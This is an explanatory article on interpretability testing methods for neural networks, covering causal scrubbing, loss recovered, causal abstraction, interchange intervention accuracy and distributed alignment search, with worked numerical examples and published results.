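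4. If the hypothesis treats the node as unimportant, take its activation from any random input. All the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one such input.
5. On reaching the input, compute forwards from the values collected, and score the output against the label kept in step 1.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many repetitions. Every substitute comes from a real input, so each activation keeps its usual range of values and loses only its connection to the original input. Unimportant nodes share an input because the result would otherwise depend on how finely the researcher had divided the graph. With separate inputs, a layer drawn as twelve heads would get twelve random inputs instead of the one it would get if drawn as a single node.

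### Why the graph becomes a tree

In a normal run, each component computes one output, which every later component reads. Causal scrubbing often needs several outputs from the same component. If an early head feeds two later heads, the algorithm may draw a different input for each later head, so the early head has to run on both inputs.

Redwood Research therefore unrolls the graph into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. This makes the test stricter. If the two later heads need information about the same sentence, and the hypothesis doesn't include this requirement, the separate inputs will break the connection.

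The number of paths can grow quickly. An interpretation with ten layers of three nodes, each feeding every node in the next layer, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. One of the method's developers at Redwood Research confirmed in a reply to a reader that the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Unimportant parts of the network don't multiply the number of paths in this way, so a small interpretation of a large network can still be practical to test.

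### A small example

This example adapts one from Redwood Research. The input is three whole numbers from 0 to 7, all equally likely. The right answer is "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. The network has four components: A turns on if the first number is above 3, B turns on if the second is, C copies the third, and D ignores C and answers "yes" if A or B is on. The network always gives the right answer.

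The true hypothesis describes A, B and D in exactly these terms and leaves out C. One run might go as follows.

| Step | What the new input must match | Input drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Nothing | (5, 6, 7) | The right answer is "yes" |
| D | Whether either of the first two numbers is above 3 in the reference | (7, 0, 4) | Yes |
| A | Whether the first number is above 3 in D's input | (6, 2, 1) | A is on |
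| B | Whether the second number is above 3 in D's input | (1, 3, 5) | B is off |
| C | Nothing | (0, 7, 2) | C is 2 |

D receives A on and B off, so it correctly answers "yes". Other draws would give different activations but never a wrong answer, so the error rate stays at 0.

Now suppose a researcher overlooks B and claims that the network checks only the first number. B's activation then comes from a random input. The output is still correct when the first number is above 3, because the answer is "yes" regardless of B. When the first number isn't above 3, the answer depends on B, which now matches the original input only half the time. The scrubbed network is therefore wrong on 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of inputs.

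Another researcher might find all the right components but think that D requires both of the first two numbers to be above 3. Under this hypothesis, (7, 0, 4) and (1, 2, 4) are interchangeable at D, because neither meets that requirement. But the network outputs "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. The error rate is 33%, higher than when the researcher left B out altogether. A faithfulness test would give this circuit a perfect score, because it contains every component that matters. Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis because it is wrong about what D computes.

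### Loss recovered

To make scores easier to compare, Redwood Research reports how much of the network's performance survives:

loss recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − model loss)

The randomised loss comes from shuffling the labels, so that the network's answers no longer have anything to do with the questions. If the model's loss is 2.0, the randomised loss is 4.0 and the scrubbed loss is 2.4, then

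(4.0 − 2.4) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 80%

In the small example, shuffling the labels gives an error rate of 37.5%. The true hypothesis therefore recovers 100%, the one that omits B recovers 33%, and the one that misdescribes D recovers 11%.

The result can be below 0% or above 100%, so it isn't really a fraction. Like a faithfulness score, it also depends on the baseline. A baseline of 3.0 instead of 4.0 would change the 80% above to 60%.

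### A classifier for parentheses

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that predicts whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, meaning that each opening parenthesis has a matching closing one after it. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. On random strings it is right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30.

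Earlier work had suggested that the model makes two checks. The count check passes if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon check reads from right to left and fails if the opening parentheses ever outnumber the closing ones. Under the first hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the count check, and head 2.1 outputs the result of the horizon check. The scores below come from Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work.

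| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three heads report the two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 2. As 1, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 3. As 2, with an account of where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 4. As 2, with an account of what head 2.1 reads at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
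| 5. As 4, with a more accurate description of an earlier head | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 6. Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The second hypothesis scores higher because it is more accurate. Head 2.0 tends to treat a string such as ")(()" as unbalanced even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its output must also depend on the first parenthesis. Adding this to the hypothesis cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The earlier score of 88% hadn't made the omission obvious. Chan and colleagues warn that the method hardly penalises a variable that is slightly wrong but closely correlated with the right one.

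More detailed hypotheses usually score lower because they permit more swaps. The fourth hypothesis allows a separate input to be swapped in at every position of a string. Head 2.1 rejects a string if it detects a problem at any position, so small inaccuracies add up. If each of 40 positions had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the head would wrongly reject 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55% of balanced strings.

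A model that ignored its input could score higher than the final 72%, so that figure is not the share of the model that Redwood Research understands. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half the final scrubbed loss, and the formula would give it a score of 87%. The scrubbed model is still right more often, on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because it is often confident when it is wrong.

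### Induction in a small language model

The second case study concerns induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has already occurred. A text that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later contains "Mrs. Durs" should continue with "ley". In the standard explanation, a previous token head records at "ley" that "urs" came just before. At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "ley".

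*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, tests this explanation on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. The test texts all end in tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on them is 0.160, and it rises to 0.213 if the two induction heads receive a different text. The scores measure how much of this 0.053 gap a hypothesis recovers, so they aren't comparable with the scores for parentheses.

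The experimenters scrubbed the inputs to the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately and then all three together.

| Hypothesis about what feeds the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
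| Run four first-layer heads without scrubbing them | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describe three of those heads more precisely instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard explanation recovered only 35%. It assumes that the query comes straight from the current token, but first-layer heads also transform that token's representation in predictable ways. Including their average effect raised the score to 62%. Induction heads might also respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, so the next version let queries and keys use three tokens, which raised the score to 76%.

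The experimenters then noticed that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Averaging their attention over many texts hides this. When the experimenters left these heads and the previous token head unscrubbed, the score rose to 91%, but the hypothesis no longer explained what those heads do. In the last version, they treated three of the heads as if they attended only to the current token, and scrubbed the difference between the output this would give and the real output. The score fell to 86%, which the experimenters accepted in return for a more specific hypothesis.

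*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) applies path patching to a simpler kind of test, in which the hypothesis specifies which paths carry information but little about what that information means. The researcher removes all the supposedly unimportant paths at once, then traces any change in behaviour to the paths responsible.

### What a joint test adds

If each part of a hypothesis does well on its own, the whole can still do badly. In the first row of the induction table, the three separate tests lose 49, 21 and 10 percentage points. Simple addition would leave 20%, but the joint test recovers 35%. The product of the separate scores comes much closer:

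0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 36%

The product is within two percentage points of the joint score in the other four rows too. This makes sense, because a head has to both attend to the right position and copy the right thing. The separate tests alone couldn't have shown whether to add the losses or multiply the scores.

A joint test can also reveal components that appear to do nothing when patched individually. In the earlier example of a network that answers correctly when at least six of ten components are on, patching any one has no effect. Suppose half the inputs turn all ten on and the other half turn them all off. A researcher who trusted the single patches and called all ten unimportant would recover nothing, because the network's answer would no longer depend on the original input. Calling five important would leave the network wrong on a quarter of inputs. Calling any six important would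 recover 100%, so the test can't show that the other four also take part.

A low joint score doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong. The researcher can find out by scrubbing one part at a time, as in the induction tests, or by looking at the examples with the highest loss. Chan and colleagues suspect that head 1.1 accounts for some of the missing performance on parentheses. It seems to detect some failures of the horizon check and pass that information to head 2.0, a path that the final hypothesis treats as unimportant.

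Variengien, who helped describe the IOI circuit, also tested it with causal scrubbing. He left the MLPs alone, as the original study had, and scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit, using sentences with the same template but different names. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later called the IOI results "mediocre" in a comment on the Redwood Research post.

### Errors that cancel out

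Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits from left to right, and they wrote 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions. The hypothesis with the true order had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the one that swapped only the first two digits. The loss was higher the more of the order a hypothesis got wrong.

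They also found false hypotheses that scored 100%. One program adds several digits and a last number, either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces this number at random, with the following results.

| Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

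The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before. Scrubbing improved some answers and worsened others by the same amount. The changes can cancel out like this only if the network makes mistakes that scrubbing can correct, so the risk is greatest when the network performs badly.

Comparing losses example by example would expose the problem. The average error falls from 2 to 1 when the last number is 1, and rises from 2 to 3 when it is −1. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual examples for this reason.

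One reader suggested comparing the network's full output before and after scrubbing instead of its loss. Someone replied that a network may contain random interference that affects individual outputs but not average performance, and that a good explanation doesn't need to reproduce this interference. This is a reasonable defence of using the loss if the researcher wants to explain why the network does well on average, but a much weaker one if they want to predict what it will do with a particular input.

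Breaking a correlation can also raise a score for the wrong reason. Chan and colleagues made their fourth hypothesis about parentheses more specific by dividing the inputs to head 2.1 into smaller parts, each with its own random input. This should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the improvement was unjustified.

### Hypotheses too vague to fail

A hypothesis can pass because it specifies very little. The least specific hypothesis has a single node, for the claim that the whole network outputs the right label. It permits swaps only between inputs with the same label, so it recovers essentially all of the network's performance without explaining how the network computes the label. Interpreting the score therefore requires considering how much the hypothesis specifies.

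Scheurer and colleagues give a less obvious example. A program takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/a is less than 1/b. The hypothesis that it checks whether a is greater than b will score 100%, since the two rules always agree on these digits. The test could distinguish between the rules if the hypothesis described the separate steps of the calculation. Similarly, a hypothesis with a single node labelled "sorts a list" fits any sorting method, but one that sets out the steps of a particular method should fail on a network that uses another.

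Rules that agree on the chosen data may also disagree elsewhere. For example, the rules "a > b" and "1/a < 1/b" agree whenever both numbers are positive, but when a = −2 and b = 3, only the second is true. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an explanation should reassure us no more than the most malicious mechanism that fits it would.

Causal scrubbing can miss rare behaviour even when the dataset includes it, because the loss is averaged over all inputs. Suppose a hypothesis omits a mechanism that matters on one input in 1,000, and scrubbing raises the loss on those inputs by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.005. If the model's loss is 2.0 and the randomised loss is 4.0, the hypothesis still recovers 99.75% of the difference. If the omitted mechanism produces the model's response to dangerous requests, the researcher needs a dataset with many such requests to detect the omission.

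Causal scrubbing cannot test a claim that an activation represents a variable with a different value for every input in the dataset. The only input that matches the reference is then the reference itself, so the activation does not change and the claim passes whether or not it is true.

Redwood Research expects that an adversary could expose many false hypotheses by adding details that restrict the allowed swaps. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis has left out something important. Another proposal is to search for the most damaging swaps a hypothesis allows instead of choosing swaps at random. One of Scheurer's co-authors replied that judging a hypothesis by its worst result would avoid cancellation but might reveal less about how wrong the hypothesis is.

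### How researchers use it now

One of the developers of causal scrubbing wrote a few months after publication that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret its scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he couldn't say whether one that scored 50% was mostly right or practically useless. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

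Shlegeris still thinks loss recovered is the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for, "by a pretty large margin". But he considers the negative results the main contribution, and his team stopped doing interpretability research a few months later, partly because of them. Measuring faithfulness matters less to him because he doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. He also wrote that there "hasn't been much followup", but another commenter disagreed and listed several uses.

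Researchers seem to have rarely run the full algorithm in 2025 and 2026, though the evidence is thin. In March 2026, the top entries in LessWrong's list of posts on causal scrubbing dated from 2022 to 2024. The method's influence is easier to see in other tools. One of ACDC's developers says causal scrubbing inspired it, and benchmarks such as MIB also swap activations between prompts. But these tests have no interpretation graph, so they can't check what a component represents.

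## Causal abstraction: comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the network's answer unchanged. Causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the answer, and the network passes only if it gives the new answer that the algorithm predicts. The researcher therefore has to write the hypothesis as an algorithm whose parts they can change while it runs.

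### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. For example, an algorithm that adds three numbers might have the inputs a, b and c and two more variables:

S = a + b

T = S + c

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations, and its weights determine the mechanisms. Researchers can therefore compare a network with an algorithm, even if the network has millions of variables and the algorithm has five.

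An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with fixed values. If a researcher sets S to 9, S no longer depends on a or b, but T still equals S + c. Giving a model an input is also an intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

An alignment map assigns a separate group of activations to each variable of the algorithm and specifies which value each pattern of activations stands for. Some activations may belong to no group. The map provides a translation τ from complete states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm.

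The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(N_i) = A_ω(i)

Here N_i is the state the network reaches under the intervention i. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it finish running, and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same state.

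The condition comes from research on causal models in general. When each variable of the algorithm has its own group of lower-level variables, the relation is called constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues credit several papers with introducing it, including *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019) by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Beckers and Halpern required every pattern in a group to stand for some value of the algorithm's variable. Geiger and colleagues dropped this requirement. Their version suits neural networks better, because most possible activation patterns never arise on any input and have no obvious meaning.

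Interchange interventions avoid these meaningless patterns. The researcher patches in activations from a second input and sets the algorithm's matching variable to its value on that input. The two interventions correspond even if nobody knows how the network encodes the variable. The correspondence fails only if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, in which case the alignment is wrong.

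### Adding three numbers

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network always gives the right sum, and a researcher thinks one of its neurons holds S. The test uses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), which supplies the replacement value.

1. Run the algorithm on the base. S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 9 and the output is 15.
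3. Run the algorithm on the base again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the source and store the neuron's activation. Then run the network on the base with the stored activation in place. The network passes if it outputs 12.

The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so an output of 12 shows that the network has combined information from both. But the test is weak because each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. The network would also output 12 if the neuron held b + c, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The source (4, 6, 9) avoids this problem because its numbers differ from those in the base by different amounts.

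| What the patched neuron holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Even with the better source, the network will pass every such test if the researcher patches a group of neurons that holds a and b separately, because the output depends only on their sum.

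A full test also patches c, and then S and c together from different sources. Geiger and colleagues did this exhaustively for a small network whose weights they had set by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for patching one variable, and 81³ = 531,441 for patching both from separate sources. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample of the combinations.

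### How much an algorithm can leave out

Every constructive alignment combines up to three simplifications: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Geiger and colleagues illustrate them with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three intermediate variables:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

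The output is (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) / 2, which always equals the larger number. Geiger and colleagues drop Y₃, merge Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, and reduce that variable to a yes-or-no value recording whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting algorithm determines which number is larger and outputs it.

They present this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but an interchange intervention shows that it isn't one. On the input (3, 1), Y₁ is 2, Y₂ is 0 and Y₃ is 4, so the output is 3. On the input (9, 1), Y₁ is 8 and Y₂ is still 0. Patching these values of Y₁ and Y₂ into the first run gives (8 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 6. The algorithm predicts 3, because the first number is larger in both inputs. The last simplification went too far, because it kept only the sign of the difference, while the network also uses its size. The algorithm still gives the right answer on every input, so ordinary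 testing would never reveal the problem.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the exact condition. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the two sides of the equation agree. It requires choosing how to compare two outcomes, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the results, such as by an average or, as Beckers and colleagues proposed earlier, by the largest error.

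The most common version is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = interventions with matching outputs / interventions tried

If the base and source are always the same input, patching changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. A network can have an IIA of 100% in this case and a much lower IIA when the base and source differ.

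IIA compares only outputs, whereas the definition of abstraction compares complete states. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* that an algorithm can therefore score 100% even if it includes steps the network doesn't perform. Suppose an algorithm for addition also computes a × b but never uses the result, and a researcher matches that step to a neuron that doesn't affect the network's output. Intervening on the step and the neuron changes neither output, so the extra step doesn't lower the score.

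### Chance levels

IIA has no fixed chance level. In the task with pairs of shapes, if the three shapes are equally likely, a pair matches with probability 1/3. Suppose the researcher wrongly thinks that an idle neuron holds the result for the first pair. Patching it leaves the network's answer unchanged, which is what the algorithm predicts whenever the base and source have the same result for that pair. The neuron's IIA is then

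(1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 ≈ 56%

Patching the network's final output also scores 56%, because the source's answer matches the prediction whenever the base and source have the same result for the second pair. In the addition task, with digits from 0 to 9, an idle neuron proposed as S scores 6.7%. A score of 56% is therefore no better than chance on the first task, though it would be far above chance on the addition task.

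The researcher can avoid both false positives by choosing a base and a source whose answers both differ from the one the algorithm predicts after the swap. Suppose that only the first pair matches in the base, and only the second pair matches in the source. The right answer to each is "no". If the researcher replaces the first result in the base with the one from the source, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm predicts "yes". Swapping the value of an idle neuron, or of one that copies the final output, would give "no".

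### What a score of 85% leaves open

On the shapes task, a score of 85% covers about two-thirds of the distance from chance to a perfect score:

(85 − 56) / (100 − 56) ≈ 66%

The score doesn't show why the other interventions fail. The network might follow the algorithm everywhere but make occasional errors. It might also follow the algorithm perfectly on some inputs and use a different method on the rest. If p is the share of inputs on which the algorithm holds, both inputs in a random pair are of that kind with probability p². If all other pairs pass at the chance rate, then

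p² + 0.56 × (1 − p²) = 0.85

which gives p ≈ 0.81. So the algorithm could be exactly right for four-fifths of inputs and wrong for the others. A third possibility is that the activation holds a different variable, which usually has the same effect as the one in the hypothesis.

The network's own mistakes can also lower the score. If it gets some of the original questions wrong, it will probably fail some interventions even with the right alignment. Researchers therefore often test only inputs that the network answers correctly, but the result then applies only to those inputs.

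### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) test pairs of inputs to find out which inputs a hypothesis works for. Two inputs are interchangeable if patching between them, in both directions and for every variable, gives the output the algorithm predicts. They search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are interchangeable, then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This helps show whether the groups reflect a real difference between inputs or an accident of the sample.

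They first fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the expression "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true about half the time. They deliberately began with an incomplete hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. One activation in layer 7 had an IIA of about 78% for that variable. The intervention worked mostly on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was o₃.

This suggests that the activation held o₃, and a separate search did locate o₃ there. The score fits too. If an activation holds exactly o₃, patching it gives the source's answer whenever o₃ is true in the source, which is half the time. When o₃ is false in the source, the patch passes if "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of 5/8. The expected IIA is

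1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 ≈ 81%

A score close to 80% can thus come from a nearly perfect representation of the wrong variable.

Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a new variable and repeated the analysis on an earlier activation, which led them to o₁. They eventually recovered the whole expression, and the result favoured it over "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which gives the same answers by different steps.

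In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked well when the relevant sentence was one of the first three or the last, and badly for the six in between. IIA was 90% on new inputs chosen by a classifier that used only the sentence's position, and 98% on those chosen with sparse autoencoder features.

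In the third test, Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city and nothing else about the city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. They conclude that the activations distinguish a few large groups of languages but don't represent language in general.

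The 98% is weak evidence even for English and Spanish. Swapping activations between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so an activation that has no effect on the answer would also pass. The same problem affects part of the logic task. Whenever "o₁ and o₂" is true, the final answer is true too, so swaps among those inputs should never change it. The result for Gemma is more convincing because its group includes four positions, and a swap between two of them should change the answer.

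The method also requires an algorithm and an alignment to start from. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Is causal scrubbing stricter?

Jenner and colleagues show that neither causal scrubbing nor causal abstraction is the stricter test in every case. Causal scrubbing keeps the algorithm's variables at their original values, so it never checks what would happen if one of them changed.

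Suppose a network computes S = a + b in one neuron, holds c in another, and adds the two. In every test input, c happens to equal a + b, as in (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9). A researcher correctly identifies what the two neurons hold but thinks the network doubles the larger value.

- **Causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis.** For the input (1, 2, 3), it replaces the first neuron's activation with one from another input where S is 3, and the second neuron's with one from another input where c is 3. The network still outputs 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.
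- **Interchange interventions reject it.** Patching the first neuron from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) makes S equal 9 while c stays at 3. The algorithm predicts 18, but the network outputs 12.

The second test succeeds because it creates a combination of values that never occurs in the data. Some researchers may not consider this a fair reason to reject the hypothesis, since the hypothesis correctly describes the network's behaviour on every test input. But the result would matter to anyone who wants to know what the network would do with other inputs.

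The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Jenner and colleagues describe a network with five identical components that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10. The network answers "yes" if at least three components do. In their false algorithm, two components check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both. This algorithm answers "yes" if at least four components do.

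The false algorithm has an IIA of 100% if the researcher patches only one component at a time, because the difference shows up only when two are patched together. Suppose that the base is 3, the source is 7, and the researcher patches the two components that supposedly check for "at least 5". In the algorithm, four components now output "yes", so it predicts "yes". In the network, only two do, so it outputs "no".

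Causal scrubbing rejects the false algorithm because it changes several components in the same run. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18 and the original input is 7, scrubbing may replace the first two components' activations with those from 18, which, like 7, is at least 5. In the same run, it may replace the next two components' activations with those from 1, which, like 7, is at most 10. All four components then output "no". The scrubbed network gives the right answer for 7 only 11 times out of 16.

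Interchange interventions on several variables at once would also reveal the error, so researchers who report IIA should say how many variables they patched together. But a random sample of combinations may miss the ones that reveal the error, whereas causal scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis in each run.

### One description for several methods

Geiger and colleagues show that many methods amount to comparing a network with a simple causal model. They describe path patching as a chain of interchange interventions, in which the value patched into one component comes from a run that already contains another patch. The other methods differ mainly in the simple model they use.

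| Method | Simple causal model | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | Input, component, output | The input affects the output only through the component, if the component explains the whole effect |
| Circuit analysis | Input, on-off switch, output | The behaviour survives when the switch cuts every connection outside the circuit |
| Causal scrubbing | Input, on-off switch, output | The behaviour survives when the switch makes the swaps that the hypothesis allows |
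| Test of an algorithm | Input, the algorithm's own variables, output | Changing any of these variables changes the output as the algorithm predicts |

Describing the methods in the same terms makes it easier to see how much each can show. The model for circuit analysis has no variable for anything the circuit represents, such as which name is repeated, so the test can't show what the circuit's parts compute. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about ablation, which can show that a network uses a concept but not how it uses it.

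It also describes faithfulness, loss recovered and IIA in the same terms. Each score results from choosing a way to compare outcomes, a set of interventions and a way to summarize the results. If two studies disagree, researchers can check which of these choices differ.

But the theory doesn't determine which choices are right, and Geiger and colleagues let that depend on the purpose of the explanation. Calling a patching result a case of causal abstraction also doesn't make it stronger, since the result still supports only the simple model behind it.

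Researchers also have to find the activations that hold each of the algorithm's variables. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible alignments astronomically large, because a variable may correspond to part of a representation or to several representations together. Geiger and colleagues also allow researchers to translate activations into new coordinates before aligning them. If that translation is unrestricted, almost any algorithm can be made to fit the network.

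## Searching for where a variable is stored

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to know which activations to swap. Early tests of causal abstraction tried one group of neurons after another, on the assumption that each variable has its own neurons. But trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons and use the same neurons for several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in activation space instead of neurons.

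### A variable spread over two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The obvious algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, then checks that both are 1. Suppose a researcher thinks H₁ holds the first variable, and tests this with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The algorithm predicts "true", because x₁ = 1 comes from the source and x₂ = 1 comes from the base.

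| Run | H₁ | H₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with H₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with Y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Swapping H₁ fails, and the researcher might conclude that the network doesn't follow the algorithm. But both neurons contain some of each input. The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back separates the two:

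Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = x₁

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ = x₂

Every swap of Y₁ or Y₂ gives the predicted answer. The algorithm was right, and the researcher's only mistake was looking for its variables in the wrong coordinates.

### How DAS finds the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates, k, to assign to the variable. The procedure then goes as follows:

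1. Start with any orthogonal matrix R. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and its transpose Rᵀ undoes it.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and store the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both by R, replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and multiply by Rᵀ to return to ordinary activations.
4. Let the network finish its run from there, and compare its output with the one the algorithm predicts for the matching intervention.
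5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the predicted answer becomes more probable, and repeat with other inputs.

If P is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, step 3 produces the activation

h* = Rᵀ [(I − P)Rh_b + PRh_s]

The loss that training reduces is

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | h*)

where y* is the algorithm's prediction and the sum runs over pairs of base and source. A swap after which the network gives y* a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that leaves it at 0.1 adds 2.30. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own coordinates and its own source. Training changes only R, never the network or the algorithm.

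Gradient descent makes a very large search manageable. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds. The researcher still has to choose the layer and k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. It learns where the boundaries between variables fall and gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value to use.

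### The hierarchical equality experiment

The main test of DAS used the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

Psychologists use this task to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The network whose weights Geiger's group set by hand had neurons for each comparison. This time, the group trained a three-layer network on objects represented by random vectors. It answered every question correctly, including those about objects it had never seen.

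They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first stores the results of both comparisons, the second stores only the result for the first pair, and the third stores which object x₁ is and leaves the rest to the last step. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 coordinates per variable. Half of the pairs match, so swapping coordinates that do nothing would score about 50%.

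| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First comparison only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of x₁ | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Both comparisons, best group of neurons instead of DAS | 60% | 56% | 52% |

In the first layer, the network behaves exactly as if it stored the two comparisons, but no group of adjacent neurons holds either one. The scores fall almost to chance in later layers, perhaps because those layers have already combined the comparisons into an answer.

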